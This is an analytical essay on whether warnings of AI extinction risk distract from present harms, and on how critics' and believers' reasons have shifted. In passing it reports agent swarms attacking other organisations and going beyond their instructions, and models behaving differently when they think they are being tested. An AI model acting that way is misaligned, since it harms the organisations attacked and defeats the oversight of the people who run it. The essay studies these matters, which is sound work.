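The distraction hypothesis is that ministers, editors and donors would have done more about wrongful arrests, unpaid artists and harmful chatbots if they had heard less about extinction. Nobody can observe what they would have done. Attention is limited, but that does not make the hypothesis true. Donors who fund research on extinction might otherwise have bought malaria nets, not audits of hiring software. And a reader alarmed by a story about runaway AI may become more suspicious of hiring software too.

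### The argument in premises

Critics usually assert the hypothesis in a sentence or two. Swoboda and colleagues turned it into a formal argument, drawing on the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by Thorstad and press reports of remarks by Gebru and others:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
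2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

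Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than attention to extinction risk, since it could have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played the dangers down. AI companies also do not always steer the conversation towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable, and Google took the feature offline. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

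These replies weaken the first premise, but most of them show only that politicians and companies still gave some attention to present harms. The hypothesis requires only that they gave less than they otherwise would have. The formal version also combines four effects in one premise, although a critic needs only one of them to be real and harmful. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, an engineer worried about biased output might clean the training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a team with one budget would have to choose between the two goals.

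### What headlines do to readers

The best evidence concerns individual opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

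One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated AI's *capability* to cause each outcome, the *likelihood* of the outcome within ten years, or its *impact* if it happened. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the existential-risk headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate risks. The table shows the headlines' effects.

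| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
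| Immediate risks: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment corrects for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without a correction, three or four of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

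Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant after the correction. The exception, which is the result that best supports the critics, comes from the second experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance. The third experiment had more participants and did not reproduce the drop. Its published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop of 0.42 unlikely. But the two experiments differed. Half of the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

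In the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

These experiments cannot show the effects of years of coverage, because participants spent only a few minutes reading five headlines. By February 2024 they had also lived through a year of warnings, so even the control group had probably heard plenty about extinction. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly without trading one off against the other, whereas legislators have to divide limited debating time between bills. An experiment that made people divide a fixed budget would test the critics' complaint more directly, especially if the participants were legislators or grant-makers. Hoes's own claim was weaker than the paper's title. She told the University of Zurich, for *Current AI Risks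 More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that talk of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the experiments test, from an effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thought the second had not occurred either, because the two camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

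### Agendas and official mandates

The hypothesis has more support when applied to institutions. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process put speculative catastrophes ahead of documented harms. They call the result a "visibility gap". To help close it, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories.

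The review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues shows that the governments had plenty of research on present harms to draw on. It does not measure the gap, because it covered academic papers, not agendas, speeches or communiqués.

Erich Grunewald, whose 2023 analysis provides much of Swoboda and colleagues' evidence, examined the summit's agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the people who worry about extinction, but he counted the agenda as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find the summit's focus unsurprising, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming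 and leave habitat loss to others.

The organisers' explanation is good only if someone does deal with bias elsewhere. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded the same year, was one body that could have done so. According to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

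In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN (2025) that the change was disappointing.

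The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) added that his department was handling bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

So a public body did set aside one present harm to concentrate on what ministers considered more serious. The institute's new priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. Fraud and abuse are also present harms. Kyle mentioned possible danger from the models themselves only near the end of his letter, as something the country must not ignore. The institute moved mostly from fairness towards crime and national security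 rather than towards extinction risk, and ministers presented the move as part of a plan for economic growth.

A critic could reply that extinction warnings helped create an institute that ranks risks by severity, and that this ranking made it easy to drop bias. This is plausible, but testing it would require figures for the department's spending and staffing on bias before and after February 2025, which neither the announcement nor Kyle's letter gives.

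### Where the money went

Grunewald also looked at grants, searches and social media. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so its annual support for DAIR rose by about two-thirds after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Over the same period, Ford more than doubled its grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and shortened the term from five years to three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

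Google searches for most of the critics and organisations that Grunewald tracked were at least as frequent after the warnings as before, and several critics gained Twitter followers faster. He used a simple statistical model to try to isolate the effect of interest in extinction, and for most topics he could not distinguish that effect from zero. He found a moderate negative effect for copyright, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. He also assumed that no hidden cause affected several of the topics at once, which he admitted was unrealistic.

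These figures rule out a collapse in support for work on present harms, but they are weaker evidence against a smaller loss. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 awards may partly reflect decisions made before the warnings. That objection applies less to a pledge from October 2025, when ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI to give people more say in how AI develops. The pledge also covers education and culture, so not all of it will go to the harms that DAIR describes. Even so, philanthropies on the critics' side could evidently still raise money two and a half years after the pause letter.

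*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a stronger version of the hypothesis. It argues that governments and funders are putting attention and money into rules that nobody can design until the threatening system exists. It also argues that the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse, which the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff calls "epistemic extortion". Against the first claim, governments can apply some rules to existing systems, such as a duty to report when an agent breaks out of a test. The second claim is worth testing. Researchers could repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment and ask whether people who have read about extinction become more willing to tolerate, for instance, police face recognition.

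### What the two sides ask legislators for

If the two camps wanted incompatible laws, any law that one camp won would set back the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the demands of three groups in *The Stories We Govern By*, using one manifesto-style text from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants governments to halt or strictly limit its development. DAIR wants technology that answers to marginalised communities, and wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. The investor Marc Andreessen regards regulation as an obstacle to nearly everything good.

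MIRI and DAIR both want someone outside a company to be able to tell it not to build something, and Andreessen does not, though three texts cannot represent three movements. For anyone who wants binding rules on AI companies, whether to prevent extinction or present harms, opponents of regulation look like a bigger obstacle than the other camp.

Many specific measures would also serve both aims, as the table shows.

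| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against misalignment and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, with published results | Can reveal bias or sycophancy | Can reveal deception or resistance to being stopped |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Shows who is being hurt and how | Gives early warning of agents that exceed their instructions |
| Liability for developers | Compensates victims | Makes carelessness expensive, though nobody could sue after an extinction |
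| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes concealed harm | Exposes concealed test results |
| Documentation of training data | Helps artists and people affected by bias | Some, if it helps researchers trace bad behaviour to its source |
| Labels on synthetic media | Helps people recognise fakes | Little |
| Limits on automated firing and pay decisions | Protects workers | Little |
| Secure storage of model weights | Little | Makes it harder for thieves to take a dangerous model, or for a model to copy itself |
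| A halt to training above a set level of ability | Some, by limiting the use of electricity and water | The most direct protection, if governments can enforce it |

A measure that could serve both aims may end up serving only one, because legislators have to specify which harms it covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Critics of AI companies have long wanted measures like these. But the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither Robert Williams's arrest nor a suicide after months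 of conversation with a chatbot would meet that definition.

The state's record on present harms in the same session was mixed, though it should have been poor if attention to catastrophe had left the state unwilling to regulate anything else. Two weeks later, Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine when they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue. He also signed a law that stops companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused a harm autonomously, which is close to what the DAIR authors meant when they placed accountability with the builders. But he vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that its notice requirements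 were unfocused and would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools.

Labour protection therefore failed for much the same reason as the catastrophic-risk bill, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier because he worried about the burden on the state's AI companies. California's record shows that the two kinds of law can pass together, and that concern for business can defeat either. We can't tell from one state's record what its legislature would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

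The European Union's AI Act addresses both present harms and the risks of powerful models. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Other parts of the act cover uses of AI such as hiring. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit critical scholarship on present harms with informing the act. The drafters began with particular uses of AI and added most of the rules on general-purpose models later, so in this case concern about powerful models expanded a law on present harms rather than replacing it.

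### When present harms take the attention

Attention to present harms could also crowd out concern about extinction risk. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate risks, but their article estimates the effects of the existential-risk headlines, so it does not settle whether stories about bias make people less worried about losing control of AI.

Some people who fear extinction have decided to campaign on present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would lead the public to demand policies against the most severe risks. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly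 chosen messages. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The wording of individual messages also affected the results, and mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

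Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing doesn't prove that the suicides caused the interest, but it fits poorly with the idea that extinction dominates the public's view of AI. Whenever people have to choose, they put messages about jobs and children ahead of the one about extinction, so the extinction message is unlikely to be crowding out those concerns for most people. It could still do so among ministers and donors, whom the survey did not cover.

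Public anger about chatbots and children may lead to laws that require independent testing and incident reports, which would also help address misalignment in agents. It may equally lead to an age limit for chatbots, after which legislators turn to other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the anger to create demand for broader measures, but they tested which messages people found compelling, not which policies those people would then support.

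A campaign that talks about children because its organisers fear extinction also raises a question of candour. It invites critics to suspect its motives, as they already suspect those of AI companies. The organisers could reduce that suspicion by asking for measures that would protect children even if the risk of extinction turned out to be imaginary.

The British institute's new name suggests another way the two causes can hinder each other. Ministers dropped the word "safety" and distanced the institute from disputes about bias and free speech, but kept danger from the models themselves among their concerns. They may have thought work on catastrophic risk would be easier to defend if it was separate from those disputes. If so, the association with present harms had become a political liability for people who worry about misalignment, and the separation left people who worry about bias with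 one fewer public body to turn to.

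## How the reasons for dismissing extinction risk have changed

Some people who want strict rules for AI companies accuse those who dismiss extinction warnings of changing their reasons but keeping their conclusion. The journalist Kelsey Piper remarked that the "real problems" these critics point to had changed from algorithmic bias to agent swarms and killer robots. In The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle complains that many progressive critics dismissed the AI break-ins of summer 2026 as marketing instead of sharing the alarm about them.

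Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* describes how opponents of climate policy retreated in this way, conceding each point they had denied and moving to a new objection. They first said that the climate wasn't warming, then that people weren't causing it, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that fixing it would cost too much.

Bender, Gebru and Hanna, by contrast, had given most of their reasons by the end of 2023 and have withdrawn hardly any since. Critics could therefore more plausibly accuse them of failing to revise a reason when the evidence changed than of continually finding new ones.

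### What the critics said, and when

Gebru objected to the pursuit of godlike AI before large language models existed. When Sam Altman announced the founding of OpenAI in 2015, she wrote an angry open letter about self-centred billionaires wasting their money on such AI, according to 24.hu's *Minden szupi, szuper* (2026). She complained that the investors and researchers were white men, led by a magnate who had grown up in South Africa under apartheid. By then, AI systems were already helping to decide who could get a mortgage and whose face the police should look for.

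"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" added the argument about meaning in 2021, as a criticism of ever larger models and not as a reply to warnings of extinction. Gebru told The Markup in 2022 that if the models had certain capabilities, people should describe those capabilities instead of calling the models intelligent.

The critics added other reasons in 2023. The DAIR statement that March combined the claim that digital minds were imaginary with arguments about accountability, longtermism and the influence of a privileged few. In May, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (Pringle, 2023) reported Gebru's complaint about who was making money from AI. The same year, in a Mastodon thread quoted in The Nation, Bender argued that warnings about extinction help market AI, because software that could take over the world "must be something amazing".

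In 2024 Bender made some of her strongest claims about how little the models could do. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as telling an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". In *Correcting the Record*, Bender (2024) objected to a BBC article that portrayed her as conceding that more sophisticated AI might one day help with recipes. She called constant appeals to better future systems a trope of AI hype. In a Business Insider interview quoted on The AI Con's *News* page, Hanna called the idea of AI taking over the world "bullshit". She expected a dystopia in which employers lay off staff and hire them back for less.

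Bender's remarks to the BBC about "unsubstantiated claims of power" came shortly before a discussion of agents on her podcast. Bender dates the BBC article to 29 April 2026 in *Media*, her list of press appearances, and the Tech Policy Lab posted its summary on 14 May. Technology leaders replied that they were only warning people about an inevitable future and that safety was a priority, according to Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*.

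On 4 May, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, discussed Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI's threat to humanity. One panellist, David Krueger, said that loss of control was about agents, not chatbots. Bender described agents as text generators connected to other software so that people "can have random actions taken in the world". Hanna replied that what mattered was which connections people had made and how much control they had given up.

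After the Hugging Face incident became public, someone on X asked Gebru to debunk a widely praised account of it. The Nation reports that she refused to waste her time explaining that the Cookie Monster wasn't real, and later apologised for saying he wasn't. She gave fuller reasons in three interviews that autumn. The first was Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), on 1 October. In November she spoke to Duran (2026) for *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an episode of the Nerd Reich podcast, and to CNN, as the news site Fakti.bg reported. Bender's latest remarks appeared in the British magazine Prospect in October.

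| Date | Critic | Statement | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Bender, Gebru and others | Language models string words together without meaning | No understanding |
| 2022 | Gebru, in The Markup | Calling models "intelligent" lets companies escape responsibility | Accountability |
| March 2023 | Bender, Gebru and others, for DAIR | Digital minds are imaginary, and builders are accountable | No mind; accountability; who decides; objections to longtermism |
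| May 2023 | Gebru, quoted by Pringle | AI is a gold rush, and those in the midst of it aren't the ones who profit | Concentrated money |
| 2023 | Bender, quoted in The Nation | Talk of doom makes software seem powerful | Marketing |
| August 2023 | Hanna and Bender, in Scientific American | Models can't reason, and much research on them is "junk science" | No mind; weak evidence |
| September 2024 | Bender | Appeals to future systems are a form of hype | Weak evidence |
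| October 2024 | Hanna, quoted by The AI Con | The danger is layoffs, not a takeover | Employers' belief in AI |
| November 2024 | Bender, in The Student Life | Correct output is due to chance | Low ability |
| 2025 | Bender and Hanna, in their book | Doom estimates are a "ruse" | Marketing |
| April 2026 | Bender, quoted by the Tech Policy Lab | Companies make unsupported claims and draw attention away from harm to workers and the environment | Weak evidence; distraction |
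| May 2026 | Bender and Hanna | Agents are text generators that people have connected to other software | No mind; accountability |
| September 2026 | Gebru on X, quoted in The Nation | The danger is as real as the Cookie Monster | None given |
| October 2026 | Gebru, on Democracy Now! | Companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent to avoid liability | Low ability; marketing; accountability |
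| October 2026 | Bender, in Prospect | Society needs many kinds of expertise to counter technology companies' power | Who decides; concentrated power |
| November 2026 | Gebru, interviewed by Duran | "Magical machine gods don't exist", and fear serves the companies | No such system; marketing |
| November 2026 | Gebru on CNN, reported by Fakti.bg | Talk of future machines and national security hides discrimination and concentrated power | Distraction; concentrated power |

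### How far the reasons moved

The table supports the main point of the critics' defence, that they did not invent these reasons after agents had made the parrot comparison look weak. Accountability and concentrated power were already in the DAIR statement of March 2023, and Gebru had complained about rich men's influence on AI eight years before that.

Piper's remark is about the critics' list of harms, which is separate from their reasons for dismissing extinction. The list can change with the technology even if the critics' views stay the same. They could not have listed swarms of agents in 2021, for example, because companies were not yet running any. The list has also changed less than Piper suggests. On Tech Won't Save Us (2024), Gebru discussed the technology industry's part in Israel's military campaign in Gaza more than two years before the Hugging Face incident, and Fakti.bg's account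 of her CNN interview still includes algorithmic discrimination.

OpenAI did not want its agents to break into Hugging Face, so anyone who counts such agent swarms among the real problems has accepted that misalignment is a present harm, even if they call it something else.

The critics can also hold several reasons at once. A couple who decide against a house because it is damp, noisy and too expensive can still honestly refuse it after a surveyor finds that it isn't damp. But the remaining reasons have to support the same decision, and the critics' defence is weaker on this point. The principle that companies are accountable for their products is a good reason to regulate them, but it does not make a catastrophe less likely.

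Only some of the critics' reasons concern how likely a catastrophe is, and they have revised these least. Bender's description of agents' actions as "random" is hard to reconcile with the July incident, in which hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the same obstacle. She made the remark two months before the incident, but she did not revise it in her comments in Prospect. Gebru's phrase "faulty, unreliable systems" fits the incident better. An agent that attacks another company instead of doing its assigned task is faulty, and researchers make much the same complaint when they call it misaligned.

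The table does not reliably show what the critics emphasised each year, because journalists chose most of the questions and quotations, and one sentence in a magazine can leave out most of what someone said in an interview.

### If a reason failed

When people are accused of changing their reasons for dismissing extinction warnings, it is more useful to ask whether they would have stopped dismissing the warnings if a particular reason had failed. Nobody can observe this directly, but the order in which they gave their reasons and how they responded to contrary evidence provide some clues.

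Gebru would probably have kept her conclusion even if the argument about meaning had failed, because she had dismissed fears of godlike AI years before she made that argument. She told Duran that in 2015 she had asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Her most consistent reason has been her distrust of the people who fund and build AI. Breaking up the largest companies would address much of her complaint, but it would not settle whether people can control a highly capable system.

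She also told Duran that when reporters ask how she knows there are no machine gods, she tells them she isn't the person they should be asking. This is fair, since people who claim that a god is coming should supply the evidence. But an AI can be misaligned without being godlike. The Nation points out that the agents in July showed no superhuman intelligence, though they were persistent and well coordinated.

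Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a pure language model could not add single digits. Later systems could do far more, yet in 2024 Bender still attributed their correct output to chance. This suggests that either her conclusion does not depend on the models having little ability, or she doesn't accept that the evidence has changed. She reasonably refuses to give present systems credit for what later ones may do, but by the same rule, dangerous behaviour should count once a system shows it.

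Hanna comes closest to stating what would change her mind in her remark about agents. If the danger depends on what people connect a system to and how much control they give up, it grows as companies give agents more access. Narayanan and Kapoor use much the same reasoning to argue for limiting the power of AI systems. Hanna concluded instead that Krueger had diverted blame from the people who make these decisions about access and control, though both points can be true.

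Other critics rely on reasons that no discovery about the systems could refute. The Prospect article argues that the real answer to the warnings concerns how people frame the debate, not probabilities. The journalist Chris Hedges goes further than OpenAI or METR in describing the July agents, saying that the swarm developed its own goals. But the introduction to Hedges's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* still places the greatest risk with "the military-contracting capitalists" who own the technology. An argument about who owns AI can hold even if the deflationary view is completely wrong, so it provides no evidence that the technology is safe.

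### Marketing in a year of pauses

The claim that warnings are marketing leads to more definite predictions about 2026 than the critics' other reasons do. If companies issue warnings to attract customers and investors, the warnings should help their business, or at least their executives should expect them to.

There is some evidence that warnings about AI serve to attract investors. The computer scientist Cal Newport uses the term "doom trolling" for frightening people about AI to convince investors that the models are powerful. The Nation grants that years of grim warnings from executives did not stop venture capitalists from financing unprofitable companies. When the article appeared, people expected Anthropic to sell shares to the public in October at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and OpenAI to follow in 2027 at about $1 trillion. But investors may have been backing the products despite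 the warnings, and the article finds no clear sign that the warnings helped.

Other evidence counts against the view that the warnings were marketing. According to a Pew poll cited in The Nation, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, compared with 37% in 2021. These figures do not show when opinion changed or whether the warnings changed it, but a company promoting AI would not want concern to rise. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, argues that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure", because politicians were using employees' warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations.

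OpenAI's decision in September to pause the training of its latest models is also difficult to explain as advertising, because a company earns nothing from a model it has stopped building. But OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked other organisations, and a company that fears lawsuits might make the same decision. The pause is evidence that the danger had become expensive for OpenAI, though we can infer little from it about whether anyone there believes AI could cause human extinction.

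Gebru told Duran that companies had been stepping up talk of doom because they were about to sell shares and wanted defence contracts, and then added that they were now using the same talk as an excuse not to sell shares. Either explanation could be true, but neither a share sale nor its postponement can test a claim that fits both. Critics could make the claim testable by predicting, for example, that executives will warn of catastrophe more often in the months before they raise money. Researchers could then check this against the dates of the warnings.

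The claim is weakest when applied to people who lose by speaking out. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Futrelle remarks that nobody explained how a departing employee could promote a company by attacking it. Big Technology notes that whistleblowers have other incentives, such as book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, but says these don't invalidate the warnings. Sincere warnings can still be inaccurate. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and the newsletter regards all such figures as guesswork.

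In October Gebru made a better argument, about regulatory capture rather than sales. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru told Democracy Now! that executives talked about superintelligence while lobbying to police themselves, so that courts would not hold them liable under existing laws. Two days earlier, executives from several AI companies had joined President Trump at the White House to sign safety standards. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) describes the standards as voluntary. The Nation also reports that most of the measures Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that month were voluntary, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body.

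These events fit Gebru's account well but don't prove the companies planned it. Coxon's warning also led to demands in Washington for binding rules, which is a poor result for a company trying to avoid them. More importantly, companies can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, and if the danger is real, letting them police themselves is even worse. So the capture argument is a strong reason to want binding rules, and Futrelle, who takes the danger seriously, wants them too. But it gives no reason to think extinction is unlikely.

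The critics would probably still dismiss extinction risk without the marketing argument, since Gebru dismissed it long before any of these companies planned to sell shares.

### The other side's reasons changed too

People who put misalignment first have also changed their reasons while keeping their conclusion. Skeptic magazine quotes an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagined an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its "optimization target". It would neither hate nor love people, but would have other uses for their atoms. To survive, people would have to make sure it took account of how its changes affected them.

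In the newer account, the danger comes from habits that training accidentally strengthened in language models, such as getting around obstacles, rather than from a badly written formula.

| | Older account | Newer account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the aim comes from | Designers specify it, and leave something out | Training produces it, and nobody knows exactly what it is |
| What the system is like | It pursues one fixed target | It behaves differently in different contexts, but can persist within a long task |
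| Main evidence | Thought experiments and general arguments about useful steps | Experiments on trained models, and incidents involving agents |

The question put to Gebru and Bender also applies to Yudkowsky, and the answer is much the same. The single fixed target turned out to describe language models poorly, but his conclusion did not weaken as the technology changed. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

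Russell can defend himself as the critics do, by pointing to reasons that did not depend on the part that failed. Instrumental convergence, the argument that the same few steps help with almost any aim, applies whether a programmer wrote the aim or training produced it. Carlsmith already avoided assuming a single score to maximise in 2021, before ChatGPT, so that change was not an excuse made up afterwards. But when part of an argument fails, confidence in its conclusion should usually fall a little. Russell acknowledged that he had become less sure where a system's objectives would come from.

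The newer account has done better than the older one at making predictions that researchers could check. Experiments and incidents have confirmed that training on a faulty measure can produce unwanted behaviour and that agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, but not that such behaviour would grow into an attempt to take over the world.

Some believers in extinction risk can fit any test result to their view, which resembles Gebru's treatment of the share sales. If an agent misbehaves in a test, they count it as evidence of misalignment; if it behaves well, they can say that it recognised the test and hid its intentions. Their worry is legitimate, because researchers have found that models sometimes behave differently when they write that they are being tested. But anyone who relies on this argument should say in advance what good behaviour would reassure them, such as agents stopping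 when told to in thousands of ordinary jobs where they have no sign of being watched.

The critics have made a similar accusation. When Krueger told Sanders's panel that he meant agents and not chatbots, the critics' guest Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University, joked that the goalposts had just moved. The accusation is weak here because researchers worried about machines that act, such as cleaning robots, before they worried much about chatbots. Maréchal's view is understandable, though, since most of the public first heard the warnings in 2023, when the best-known AI product was a chatbot.

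### People who changed their minds

Sanders is the most prominent person to have recently started worrying about extinction. He built his career on workers' rights, and Maréchal said that at a press conference with union leaders a few weeks before the panel, he had been "really on point" about labour. She had asked people in Washington what had changed his mind, and nobody seemed to know. Bender suspected that he liked the idea of being the hero who saves humanity.

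Sanders's own reason at the panel was that leading scientists had warned of the danger. Bender fairly objected that many other scientists disagree, and that Sanders had gone from calling the danger possible to describing it as already under way. Maréchal's claim of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the danger is not fair, because the median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe was 5% in the survey of AI researchers that Kauk reported.

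Sanders kept his older concerns. Hanna acknowledged that he mentioned data centres and labour at the panel, though she thought he gave them too little time. He also complained that the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". Gebru has made the same complaint about rich men and AI since 2015, but it led her to the opposite conclusion about extinction.

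Maréchal also warned that effective altruists' donations to congressional candidates, fellowships and think tanks were encouraging progressives to ally with them. The donations may explain some people's behaviour, but she offered no evidence that they explained Sanders's.

Arvind Narayanan no longer argues that concern about extinction risk distracts from present harms, but he still considers catastrophic misalignment speculative. That judgment depends instead on whether ordinary engineering can keep AI systems under control.
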